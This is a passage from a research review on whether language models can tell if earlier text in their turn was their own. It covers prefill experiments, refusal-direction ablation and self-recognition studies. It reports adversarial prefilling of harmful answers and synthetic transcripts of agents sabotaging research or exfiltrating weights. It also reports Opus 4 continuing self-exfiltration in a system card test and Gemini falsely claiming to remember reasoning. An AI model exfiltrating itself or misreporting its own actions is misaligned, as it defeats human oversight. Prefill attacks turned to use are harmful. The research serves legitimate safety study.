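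To meet the first condition, they told a model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score, which a classifier computed from the model's activations after each turn. In one version the score rewarded, for example, positive sentiment, in another it rewarded negative sentiment, and in a third it was random. Someone reading the transcript would see the same sentence each turn with a number after it, and could not tell what the numbers measured.

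They tried this on four Llama and Qwen models, with sentences about sentiment, morality and factual truth, at five depths in the network. They measured both the classifier's output and the model's own rating of the sentence, for a total of 120 tests. The two opposite reward conditions differed significantly in the expected direction in 45 of them. More than half of these were on the sentiment sentences, and Qwen3-8B accounted for 19. All the effects were small (under 0.5 on a standard measure of effect size). When the researchers told the models that the score came from their activations, 38 tests showed a significant difference in the expected direction.

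Even the 45 successes may not reflect control. In the sentiment results for the middle layer, positivity rose under all three conditions, including the one with random scores. Higher positivity raises the score in one reward condition and lowers it in the other, and a model may well become more positive just from reading good scores.

The failures are not strong evidence against access either. The model had to discover an unnamed feature from noisy scores and then change it, which is much harder than reporting a state. Aoki and colleagues say that failing their test does not rule out the ability.

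### Outsiders who have studied the model

A fairer test compares the model with a second model trained on the same records of the first model's behaviour. As Lindsey recounts, Binder and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models fine-tuned to do so. Critics replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself.

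Later results disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gave a model a separate "observer" channel for answering questions about its behaviour. The observer beat external models trained on the same data, but the paper leaves open whether it can report internal states that the outputs do not reveal.

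Even if a model predicted its own behaviour clearly better than an outside reader could, that would not show that it recalled an earlier internal state. Singh and colleagues note that the model could work out internally what it would say and then describe that. An outside reader would find this recomputation hard to copy.

### Not needed, or not used

When an outsider matches a model's score, the model did not need internal access to achieve that score, though it may still have used it. A classifier and a model that are each right half the time may be right about different questions, and their average scores would not show this. Singh and colleagues accept that some version of these tasks could still require privileged access and that concept injection does require it, though they use misleading prompts to dispute what models detect in concept injection.

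To find out whether a model used a state, researchers have to change that state. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected a hidden state that encoded the false answer, without changing the text. On the factual questions, Gemma then predicted "high" dominance for that answer in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Gemma's predictions therefore depended on its internal states, even though a classifier could do as well without them. Singh and colleagues reply that Gemma may have been computing its prediction from the two names, and that the injection disturbed this computation. The experiment does not rule this out, because everything a model says depends on its activations in some way.

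*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where models did not use the internal state they were reporting. The researchers trained models to report internal quantities, such as the activation of a single neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers replaced the activation with a different value, reports about late layers were no better than chance, except at the last tokens before the question. The models had learned to infer the value from other signals that normally go with it, which the researchers call "causal bypass". When they included replaced values in the training, the reports followed the replacements much better and remained accurate on ordinary text.

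## Asking models whether earlier text is their own

Researchers can ask a model whether it wrote the text in its own turn, which is a more natural question than asking about its temperature or a label. They can check the answer because they can insert text the model didn't write. Psychologists first ran this kind of test on people, who did badly.

### Swapped photographs and swapped words

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and had them point to the more attractive one. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% when counting those they mentioned only afterwards. The similarity of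 the two faces did not affect how often they noticed.

Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found explanations of the swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones. Some could only be about the wrong photograph, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Others could only be about the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had picked her because she smiled. These people still had some trace of their original choice, even though they had accepted the wrong photograph.

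*Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar experiment with speech. Swedish speakers wore sound-isolating headphones and named the colours of words on a screen. On four occasions a participant said "grey" (grå) but heard a recording of their own voice saying "green" (grön), or the other way round, and the screen then asked what they had said. With the most accurate timing, participants detected 32% of the swaps, rarely with certainty. In 85% of the undetected swaps, they took the inserted word for their own. Some answered with the word they had heard. Others gave the word they had actually said, but later admitted that they thought they were correcting a slip.

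Lind and colleagues conclude that people partly find out what they have said by listening to it. *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (2015) describes a rival "comparator" view, in which speakers start with a clear intention and check what they hear against it. The result does not rule out such a check, but it suggests that the check is weak enough for a plausible word to get past it. Lind and colleagues expect that someone who names a picture of a cat and hears "mat" would not be fooled, because "mat" makes no sense there.

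In Lindsey's experiment, the inserted word "bread" fit its context poorly, so the model could have disowned it from the text alone. A test of whether a model can do more than reread the text must insert something the model could plausibly have written.

### Indie games or blockbusters

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, built a test of this kind for *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, which appeared in June 2026. They wanted to avoid text that a model would object to no matter who wrote it. For example, a model that refuses to continue a plan to take over the world may just dislike the plan. So they used 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. Each model answered seven rewordings of every question, and the researchers kept only the questions for which it chose the same option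 every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, 652 questions remained.

They then inserted text in one of three places. In the first version, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning and cut it off mid-sentence. In the second, they wrote about the first 25 words of its answer. In the third, they made up a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer. The inserted text argued either for the option the model normally chose ("same-direction") or for the other one ("opposite-direction").

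In the main experiment, the model under test had written the inserted text itself, in a separate conversation where it was told to argue for a given option. The text was therefore off-policy, although the same weights had produced it.

After the model had continued from the inserted text, the researchers asked it whether someone had tampered with any of its earlier content. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. The researchers also recorded whether the model's final choice went against the inserted text, which they call resistance. By the time of the question, the transcript contained both the insertion and the model's continuation, so the model could read any contradiction between them.

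Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the opposite-direction insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned an untouched answer. On inserted reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 67.6% and it resisted 48.6% of the time. It had the most trouble detecting made-up earlier replies.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was a better detector than Opus 4.5. It answered "not me" for 89% of the opposite-direction reasoning and 66% of the answer openings, with false-alarm rates of 4% or less. Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) and Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) also did better than chance. Four others almost never answered "not me": Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Coder (all 2025), and DeepSeek V3 (December 2024).

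### How much depends on the question

These figures depend heavily on how the researchers asked. When Opus 4.5 could reason before giving its verdict, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. Explaining in the question how prefilling works and listing signs to look for also helped, though less. On made-up earlier replies, both changes raised balanced accuracy to around 70%, from near chance with the short question. Asking only whether the model had written every word, without mentioning tampering, produced worse results than the standard question in every case.

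Warning the model at the start of the conversation that someone might have inserted text raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. The warning also made Opus 4.5 depart more often from genuine, unaltered earlier replies, in 12% of cases, up from 1%.

A warning should affect any sensible detector, because it raises the prior probability of an insertion. But the gain from reasoning does not reveal its source. A model that reasons before answering can search the transcript for oddities or consider what it would normally have answered. Either would improve its verdict without any access to what it computed earlier.

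Models rarely mention tampering unless asked. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public datasets, replaced one assistant reply in each with text from another source, and had 14 models continue the conversations. For every model, fewer than 1% of the continuations mentioned tampering. In one conversation, about a Holocaust denier, the replacement was a passage about a programming tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but ignored the passage when it only had to continue the conversation.

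*Prefill awareness*, a March 2026 forum post by Africa, Souly and colleagues on the same group's earlier results, had already described the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous. The later experiments most clearly support the claim that it is rarely spontaneous. Silence in ordinary conversation is therefore poor evidence that a model can't tell whether earlier text is its own, since a model whose replies don't mention LangChain may still answer confidently when asked.

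Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) got its AUROC of 0.80 on the same 198 conversations. The score measures detection of a change of author, not self-recognition. The original replies came from the datasets rather than the model under test, and the question was whether one reply had the same source as the others, which an outsider is equally well placed to answer. Six of the models had also supplied replacement text, and each model's results varied little with which of the six had written it. If models recognised their own writing, one would expect their own replacements to stand out. GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) scored 0.34, well below chance, because it judged the replacements less suspicious than the originals.

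The best detectors also failed to identify which sentences had been inserted. Sonnet 4 correctly denied writing a formal, bulleted reply in a casual chat about crime in Richmond, Virginia, but when it had to mark the inserted sentences, it marked one out of thirteen.

### Why models resist text they don't detect

How well models recognised a foreign answer was almost unrelated to whether they abandoned it or went along with it. Across models, places and directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

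With answer openings, Opus 4.5 detected the insertion but went along with it in 28% of cases, and resisted without detecting it in 12%. With inserted reasoning and made-up earlier replies, it more often resisted without detecting the insertion (25% and 28%) than detected it without resisting (11% and 4%).

The set-up probably explains part of this. It is hard for the model to change direction when the opening already praises blockbuster games and stops mid-sentence, and the model is asked who wrote the opening only after it has finished. After a made-up earlier reply, the model gets a new request for a final answer, so it can just answer the question again.

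Detection and resistance also depend on different features of the text. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the insertions while keeping the arguments the same. This made the odds of a "not me" verdict almost five times higher for Opus 4.5 and about 23 times higher for Haiku 4.5, but had practically no effect on resistance. Switching the text from favoring the model's preferred option to favoring the other one multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of resisting by 32, but its odds of a "not me" verdict by only 1.7. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, since its verdicts were affected by which option the text favored but not by rewording.

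So a model can resist inserted text just because it still prefers indie games. The more consistently Opus 4.5 had chosen an option beforehand, the more it resisted text for the other option, while its detection of inserted text stayed about the same. The difference was more extreme on a further set of 331 questions about ethics and the model's own values, where resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8% and balanced accuracy on detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance.

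When Opus 4.5 did reverse itself on these questions, it almost never said that somebody else had written the text. In one case, the made-up reply condemned waking a niece for school, and the model then said that waking her was fine and that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". In the harmless set, it switched from an open-plan office to a private nook and explained that its first answer, which it had never given, "leaned toward what sounds good socially". Lind's participants did something very similar when they corrected a slip they hadn't made. This makes the experiment a small test of choice blindness, though the researchers did not present it as one.

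### The cues behind a verdict

To see what detection relied on, Wang and colleagues collected 2,322 cases in which Opus 4.5 had concluded that its text was inserted and had given reasons. Another model sorted the reasons by kind, and the table shows how often each kind came up. The columns add up to more than 100% because Opus 4.5 could give several reasons in one case.

| Reason given | Inserted reasoning | Answer opening | Made-up earlier reply |
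|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual format or structure | 97.0% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| Style unlike its own | 25.3% | 76.6% | 68.5% |
| Claims to experiences or tastes it says it lacks | 7.7% | 57.2% | 43.5% |
| Contradiction between parts of the text | 15.9% | 11.5% | 50.2% |

For inserted reasoning, the reason for disowning the text was nearly always a visible tag that marked the start of a thinking block. The researchers had to put the reasoning in the visible reply because they couldn't insert text into the hidden reasoning of closed models. Opus 4.5 seldom writes such a tag when asked about saltwater and freshwater fish, so the 95% figure is partly due to the unusual format. However, the untouched answers printed for this condition also begin with a thinking block. If the rest of the untouched answers did too, the tag can't be the whole explanation, since the model disowned none of them.

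The other reasons are also based on the visible text. In one case, the inserted reasoning favoured saltwater but the answer said freshwater, which the model rightly called a contradiction. In another, an opening favoured chewy gummies, and the model objected that it does not have taste experiences. To make that objection, it had to know how Claude usually talks about itself, but anyone who has used Claude for a while knows that too.

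The model gave these reasons itself, and the face experiment suggests that such reasons may not be accurate. Changing the text provides better evidence. Rewording alone had a large effect on the Claude models' verdicts, so style does affect their judgments. The reverse experiment supports this conclusion. When the model writing the inserted text had five of the tested model's ordinary answers to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rates in the three places fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Sonnet 4.5's detection rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%.

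Other models needed a much bigger difference in style before they disowned inserted text. Wang and colleagues had the insertions rewritten as pirate talk, in capitals with rows of exclamation marks, and in "uwu" speech, which is internet baby talk. Sonnet 4.5 disowned nearly all of it. Gemma 3 disowned 1% of the capitals and 96% of the baby talk. DeepSeek V3 accepted all of its more than 2,000 pirate answers as its own, though the style was so obvious in the transcripts that it can hardly have lacked the information to tell. The researchers suggest that such text may draw a model into playing a role, and that its answer about authorship may then be part of that role.

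### Long transcripts of agents at work

Models that act as agents leave much longer records, with commands, error messages and repeated attempts. Wang and colleagues tested several kinds.

The most striking number comes from 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights out of the company. The model under test received each transcript as its own history, took one more step, and then had to say whether the earlier messages were its own. Opus 4.5 said "not me" in 88% of them. But there was no control, because the researchers could not easily get Opus 4.5 to misbehave that badly by itself. A model that disowned every bad action, including its own, would get the same score. The number says a lot about what Opus 4.5 will own up to and very little about whether it knows what it did. (Harmful insertions raise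 problems of their own, which the next section takes up.)

Developers have used similar set-ups without asking the model whether it wrote the earlier text. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test in which Opus 4 believed it had already begun copying itself to an outside system. As Wang and colleagues recount, the model generally continued, and Anthropic attributed this to "over-deference to its user", who was a past instance of the model. The test therefore measured whether the model went along with the text. As the preference questions show, this is little evidence of whether it could have detected the insertion.

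A control is easy to get for harmless work. Six models each produced transcripts of fixing bugs from SWE-bench (a standard set of real software problems), carrying out other tasks as agents, and chatting. Models then judged their own transcripts and other models'. The table gives their balanced accuracy on two of the three kinds of transcript (guessing would score 50%). For the plain question, models had to say whether they had generated the messages or someone had inserted them. The detailed question began with an explanation of prefilling.

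| Model | Bug fixing, plain | Bug fixing, detailed | Chat, plain | Chat, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 71.0% | 67.0% | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 80.0% | 76.7% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 54.3% | 86.3% | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 41.0% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 56.9% | 46.2% | 49.5% | 50.0% |

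Opus 4.5 did well on bug fixing but no better than guessing on chat, and GPT-5.2 did the reverse. If a model had a general sense of having written something, its scores should not vary this much between tasks. The Claude scores leave out transcripts by other Claude models, which would have been harder for a Claude model to tell apart from its own.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a bug fix as their own if it worked. In one example, Gemini claimed a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." Gemini had only read the transcript, so it had no such process to remember.

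Opus 4.6 had the opposite bias and answered "not me" for almost every bug-fixing transcript, including most of its own successful ones. Such a model correctly rejects nearly all the transcripts it didn't write but still scores close to 50%, which is about what Opus 4.6 scored with the plain question. The bias can't have held under every wording, because Opus 4.6 must have accepted at least 72% of its own transcripts to score 86.3% with the detailed question.

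The software that reloaded the transcripts accidentally introduced another cue by adding hidden tags full of scrambled-looking characters to GPT-5.2's messages. The models could see these tags, but people using the normal transcript viewer could not. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave the tags as its reason for saying "not me", remarking that it would not insert hidden tracking data into its replies. This answer was correct and the tags were good evidence for it, but they had nothing to do with how the text was written. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's rate of attribution by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts. On bug-fixing transcripts, the rate moved 8.5 points in the opposite direction, but that is only about four of the 47 transcripts.

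### Edited reasoning

Experimenters can also change only a few steps in a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent reasoning models could detect such changes, both while they were still reasoning and after they had finished. The models' accuracy was very modest, and they struggled to say how the reasoning had changed. Cywiński and colleagues had reported much the same in a 2025 post, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, which Wang and colleagues cite.

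This is consistent with Opus 4.5 detecting 95% of inserted reasoning, because a small edit gives a model far less evidence. Opus 4.5 had a whole foreign passage to judge, in a format it seldom used, and a visible answer that sometimes contradicted the passage.

Napa and colleagues also found that models detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own. A model that compared each token with its stored prediction should do better on its own reasoning, where the edit is the only part it did not choose. In another model's reasoning, the unedited steps are off-policy too, so an edit should stand out less. The lack of a clear advantage is only weak evidence that models do not make this comparison, because accuracy was so low that there was little room for an advantage to show.

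### The prediction that models left unused

The preference questions offer a better way to check whether verdicts use earlier predictions, because the model's habits are known. Suppose Opus 4.5 would choose blockbuster games one time in twenty. Its prediction at the start of the answer should then strongly favour indie games, and an opening that commits to blockbusters should fit that prediction badly. A detector using only the model's preference would catch every opposite-direction opening and wrongly flag one genuine answer in twenty, for a balanced accuracy of 97.5%. An outsider who did not know the model's preference could not use this method.

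Opus 4.5 caught 35% of those openings. It caught none when the text imitated its style, even though the text still argued for the option the model had rejected seven times out of seven. The model's one-word verdict therefore depended little on its preference, whether stored or recomputed.

The prediction may still have been in the cache, though. The person who praised a solemn woman's smile remembered something of the original choice but still missed the swap. Similarly, a model might store a prediction and let it affect what it writes next, but not consult it when asked who wrote the text. If a model resists the swap, that doesn't show that it consulted the stored prediction, because the question about indie games is still in the transcript and the model can answer it again.

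## Why models disown harmful answers they were made to begin

The preference questions in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* covered only harmless topics. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used harmful text. They gave 1,085 requests from four collections of harmful prompts to ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote a compliant opening for each answer and let the model write the rest. Then they asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", which Lindsey had asked Claude about "bread".

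In one case, the request was for a system that holds back political emails. Qwen3-14B continued the forced opening with its own design, and when asked whether it had meant to say that, it answered yes.

### The recognition gap

Models also disown a lot of what they wrote without interference. Llama-3.2-3B disowned 93% of its prefilled answers, which sounds impressive, but it disowned more than 85% of its natural ones too. A question that mentions an accident probably invites an apology. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure the difference between two claim rates, which they call the recognition gap:

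$$\Delta = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{natural answer}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{prefilled answer})$$

A model that made no errors would claim every natural answer and no prefilled one, a gap of 100 points. The main results cover only the prompts where the forced opening changed a safety classifier's verdict on the answer, nearly always from safe to unsafe. On these prompts, Qwen3-14B claimed 86.8% of its natural answers and 12.7% of its prefilled ones, a gap of 74.1 points. This corresponds to a balanced accuracy of ½(1 + 0.741), or 87%.

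| Model | Natural answers claimed | Prefilled answers claimed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.5% | 6.6% | +7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | +34.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | +4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | 13.0% | +42.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | +74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | +33.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |
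| Gemma-3-12B | 41.2% | 27.3% | +14.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 28.0% | +17.1 |

On average, the models claimed 25.3% of the prefilled answers as their own and only about 48% of the natural ones. The gap was small at 3 to 4 billion parameters, and Gemma-3-4B claimed prefilled answers more often than natural ones. Larger size did not guarantee better results, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one.

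The models generated everything at temperature zero, so a model that had this information and could check its earlier top choices would have had a gap close to 100 points.

### What the models said

In the main comparison, the natural answers were mostly safe and the prefilled ones mostly harmful. Anyone who knows that companies train these assistants to refuse harmful requests could read two transcripts and guess which one had the forced opening. A model could make the same guess from the text, so even a gap of 74 points doesn't require access to earlier states.

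The models' explanations fit this. Nguyen and colleagues had another model sort all 6,767 replies that disowned a prefilled answer into eight categories. About half of the Llama replies cited a policy, and about half of the Gemma replies blamed a failure of safety protocols. Qwen models most often said they had not intended the answer, without giving a reason. There was no category for replies saying that somebody else had supplied the opening, and only 0.4% of the replies fell outside the eight categories.

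Some replies hardly answered the question. One Llama reply counted as disowning even though it only declined to give guidance on violent acts. A Qwen3-4B reply counted as claiming even though it said that the model does not create inappropriate content. Replies like this one, which restated ethical principles, made up 62.5% of the Qwen models' claims, while a plain "yes" made up 10.6%. The Gemma models never gave a plain "yes".

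The classifier that labelled the replies agreed reasonably well with human annotators (0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But if two similar refusals can get different labels, part of the gap may come from how a model phrases a refusal.

### Harmless openings in the wrong place

To separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of insertion, Nguyen and colleagues also made the model begin answers with harmless, off-topic text. They took passages from the same model's answers to general-knowledge questions, such as ones about photosynthesis, and cut them to the length of the harmful openings. These passages didn't fit the request or, presumably, anything the model was about to write.

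The Qwen models didn't mind. Across all the prompts, Qwen3-14B claimed 84.1% of the answers with an off-topic opening and 83.9% of its natural ones, against 42.1% of those with a harmful opening. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. If these models had been comparing the text with their earlier predictions, the off-topic passages should have been easy to disown. The result is what one would expect if they were reacting to harm. (The model did write the rest of the answer, so in some cases it may have taken "that" to mean a later, sensible part.)

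The Gemma models did the opposite. Gemma-3-27B claimed 48.5% of its natural answers, 35.4% of those with a harmful opening and only 14.2% of those with an off-topic one. Harm can't explain the lower rate for off-topic openings. A foreign style, the main cue for detection in the preference tests, can't explain it either, because the model had written these passages itself. But a reader can tell from the text alone that photosynthesis is out of place, just as with "bread", so the Gemma result is compatible with recall but not much evidence for it. Llama-3.1-8B fell between the two families.

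### Removing the refusal direction

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the mechanism behind refusals also makes models disown the harmful answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Removing that direction stops most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

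Nguyen and colleagues removed this direction from six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and repeated the evaluation. On the prompts where the opening had changed the safety verdict, the gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all six models. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most about 2 points, so removing the direction had not simply damaged the models overall.

As a control, they removed random directions instead, ten for each model. The table gives the gaps on all 1,085 prompts, where they are smaller to begin with. It leaves out Qwen3-32B, which had almost no gap on the full set.

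| Model | Unaltered | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed (average of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +27.6 | −0.1 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +22.1 | −1.4 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +41.8 | +0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +10.1 | +0.1 | +3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +13.1 | +2.4 | +17.6 |

A random direction left the gap intact only on Gemma-3-27B. On Qwen3-14B, which had the largest gap, random directions closed it as well as the refusal direction did. The model then claimed 87.6% of its prefilled answers, up from 42.1%, and about as many natural ones as before. Its tendency to disown answers was evidently fragile, so the loss of that tendency after an intervention is weak evidence of what produced it.

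Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is sufficient to account for the gap but is not its only mediator. I would put less weight on "sufficient", because removing a direction tests whether it is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found different directions for different kinds of refusal, and some components of refusal survived the removal of one direction.

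A bigger problem with using this result to tell re-reading from recall is that removing the refusal direction also makes a model comply with more harmful requests on its own. Its natural answers become more like the prefilled ones, and its prediction at the start of the answer presumably moves closer to the forced opening ($p$ moves towards $q$, in the terms used earlier). A model that recalled its prediction perfectly would then find less of a mismatch, so its gap would shrink too. A cleaner test would remove the direction only while the model answers the follow-up question, leaving the first answer and its cache unchanged.

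### A fresh judgement of the text

The simplest explanation is that the model reads a harmful answer in its own turn, infers that an assistant like itself would not have meant it, and disowns it. It can do this without checking what it had planned to write.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to think that models can make such a judgement at the start of an assistant turn. Models that have begun a harmful answer tend to continue it. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer, well-aligned models usually stopped and refused. A simple classifier distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy using the activations at that marker. It was clearly less accurate using the activations at the last word the model had written.

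A follow-up question also opens a new assistant turn. By the time the model says whether it meant the answer, its activations probably already indicate that the answer is harmful. Even if some of that information comes from the cache, it is a judgement about the text, not a record of the model's plan.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether Gemma-3-27B could detect concept injection. Removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The suggested reason is that refusal training teaches models to deny having internal states. Removing the refusal direction helped the model report an altered activation but nearly closed its gap on prefilled answers, so the two abilities probably have little in common.

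### Asking about tampering instead

In separate runs, Nguyen and colleagues asked the models a second question, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Denying tampering counts as claiming the answer. The correct reply for a prefilled answer is yes, so this question should have been easier than the first for a model that had detected the insertion.

Qwen3-14B denied tampering in 100% of natural and 99.9% of prefilled cases. Yet more than half the time, it had said that it hadn't meant the same prefilled answers. It was thus treating those answers as its own mistakes. A model that had compared the opening with its stored predictions would have grounds to suspect that someone else had written it, since a run of unlikely words is much harder to attribute to chance than a single one. Noticing only that the answer was harmful would give it no such grounds.

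Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did show gaps of 14.1 and 17.4 points on this question. Both models usually denied tampering in both conditions, but less often after a forced opening. Removing the refusal direction cut the gaps to 1.0 and 7.9 points.

The Qwen denials could reflect the persona of a dependable assistant that stands by its work. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by telling the models to be gullible, insecure and quick to assume they were mistaken. The Qwen models still denied tampering at least 99.9% of the time. But on the first question, the same instruction eliminated the gap in four of the five models tested and left a gap of 2.7 points in the fifth. If the gap came from an ability to recognise one's own text, it shouldn't depend so much on this instruction.

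### Training models to give the right answer

Models can learn to do better on the first question. Nguyen and colleagues used three training methods to fine-tune nine of the models to claim natural answers and disown prefilled ones, then tested the models on a set of prompts kept out of training. All three methods widened the gap on every model with at least 8 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap rose from 20.7 points to between 63 and 67, mainly because the model claimed 71% to 80% of its natural answers, up from 40%.

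None of this carried over to the tampering question. Llama-3.1-8B's gap on that question fell from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3, and Gemma-3-12B's gap also shrank. Gemma-3-27B, which started with a reversed gap, got worse.

The training data may explain why models disown these answers. Every forced opening complied with a harmful request, while many of the natural answers were presumably refusals. A model could do well by standing by refusals and apologising for answers that started by complying, without learning to tell who had written the opening. Including forced openings that refused and natural answers that complied would have made this shortcut fail. Tang and colleagues' models took a similar shortcut when they learned to infer an activation from other signals.

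Training models to self-report on one kind of question sometimes generalises to others. Li, Phuong and Tan trained models to admit factual errors when asked, and the models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives in quite different settings.

The training also made most of the models more likely to continue a forced harmful opening, although it scored only their answers to the follow-up question. For Gemma-3-27B, the share of harmful answers rose from about 40% to between 66% and 68%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this happens because the same weights produce both the first answer and the later comment on it.

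### Is disowning just refusal again?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model's reply about whether it meant a prefilled answer does more than repeat its attitude to the request. Otherwise, the model would disown exactly those prefilled answers that it would have refused to write. But on 85.2% of prompts, Qwen3-32B gave a safe answer without a prefill and then claimed the prefilled answer as its own. Qwen3-14B did so on 40.7%.

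This rules out the idea that models look up whether they would have refused the request. They could still be judging the answer afresh, because a forced opening doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. For Qwen3-14B, the 40.7% of prompts comes to about 441 cases. The safety verdict changed on 456 prompts, and the model claimed 12.7% of those prefilled answers, or about 58. So in at least 383 of the 441 cases behind the argument, the classifier had also rated the prefilled answer safe, and there was little in it for the model to disown.

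The remaining cases need another explanation, especially for Qwen3-32B, which claimed half of its prefilled answers even where the verdict had changed. A model may recognise harm without acting on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and pushing a model towards refusal did not reverse its judgement of whether a request was harmful. Qwen3-32B might therefore recognise an answer as harmful and still defend it as balanced analysis.

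A better test would compare harmful answers that a model began by itself with harmful answers that it was made to begin. Gemma-3-27B could be tested this way, since about a fifth of its natural answers to the held-out prompts were harmful. If the model disowned both kinds equally often, its replies would depend on the answer's content and not on how the answer began.

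## How models process text they wrote themselves

Suppose a model writes a summary, and a user later pastes it into a new conversation and asks whether the model wrote it. The cache from the first conversation is gone, so the model can't recall its earlier predictions and must judge from the text. It may rely on a resemblance to its own style, or on how closely the words match those it would have generated. A model could use either method to detect a prefill too, so these tests indicate how well models could detect prefills without recall.

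### Picking out one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They showed each model two summaries of the same article and asked which was its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when the other summary came from one of the other two models or a human. When the two summaries changed places, GPT-3.5 switched to the other summary 58% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean the same model, and don't claim that a model has any notion of itself.

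*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) reported a negative result within months. Ten models wrote questions meant to let them recognise their own answers, much like a bank's security questions. One was to choose any entity and describe three of its powers. A model with access to its own probabilities should do well on this, because it could check which answer it would have favoured. But the models did no better on their own questions than on those from other models, and none recognised itself consistently. They mostly picked the better answer. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. Stock phrases also made answers easier to identify. Opus's accuracy was 62% on plain answers and 82% on answers that opened with a preamble.

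St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of this disagreement to how researchers set up the test. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models again tended to identify the better text as their own. The gap between two models' human-vote ratings accounted for 23% to 34% of the variation in a model's accuracy. But when a model had to choose between two texts in a user's message, estimated accuracy was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations even against an equally rated model, and clearly above chance for 17.

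Results were much weaker in the format closest to a prefill, where the models saw a single text in their own turn and had to say whether it was theirs. Against equally rated rivals, 8 of 12 models scored above chance, but all 12 were within five percentage points of chance. Unlike a side-by-side comparison, a prefill gives the model no second text to compare.

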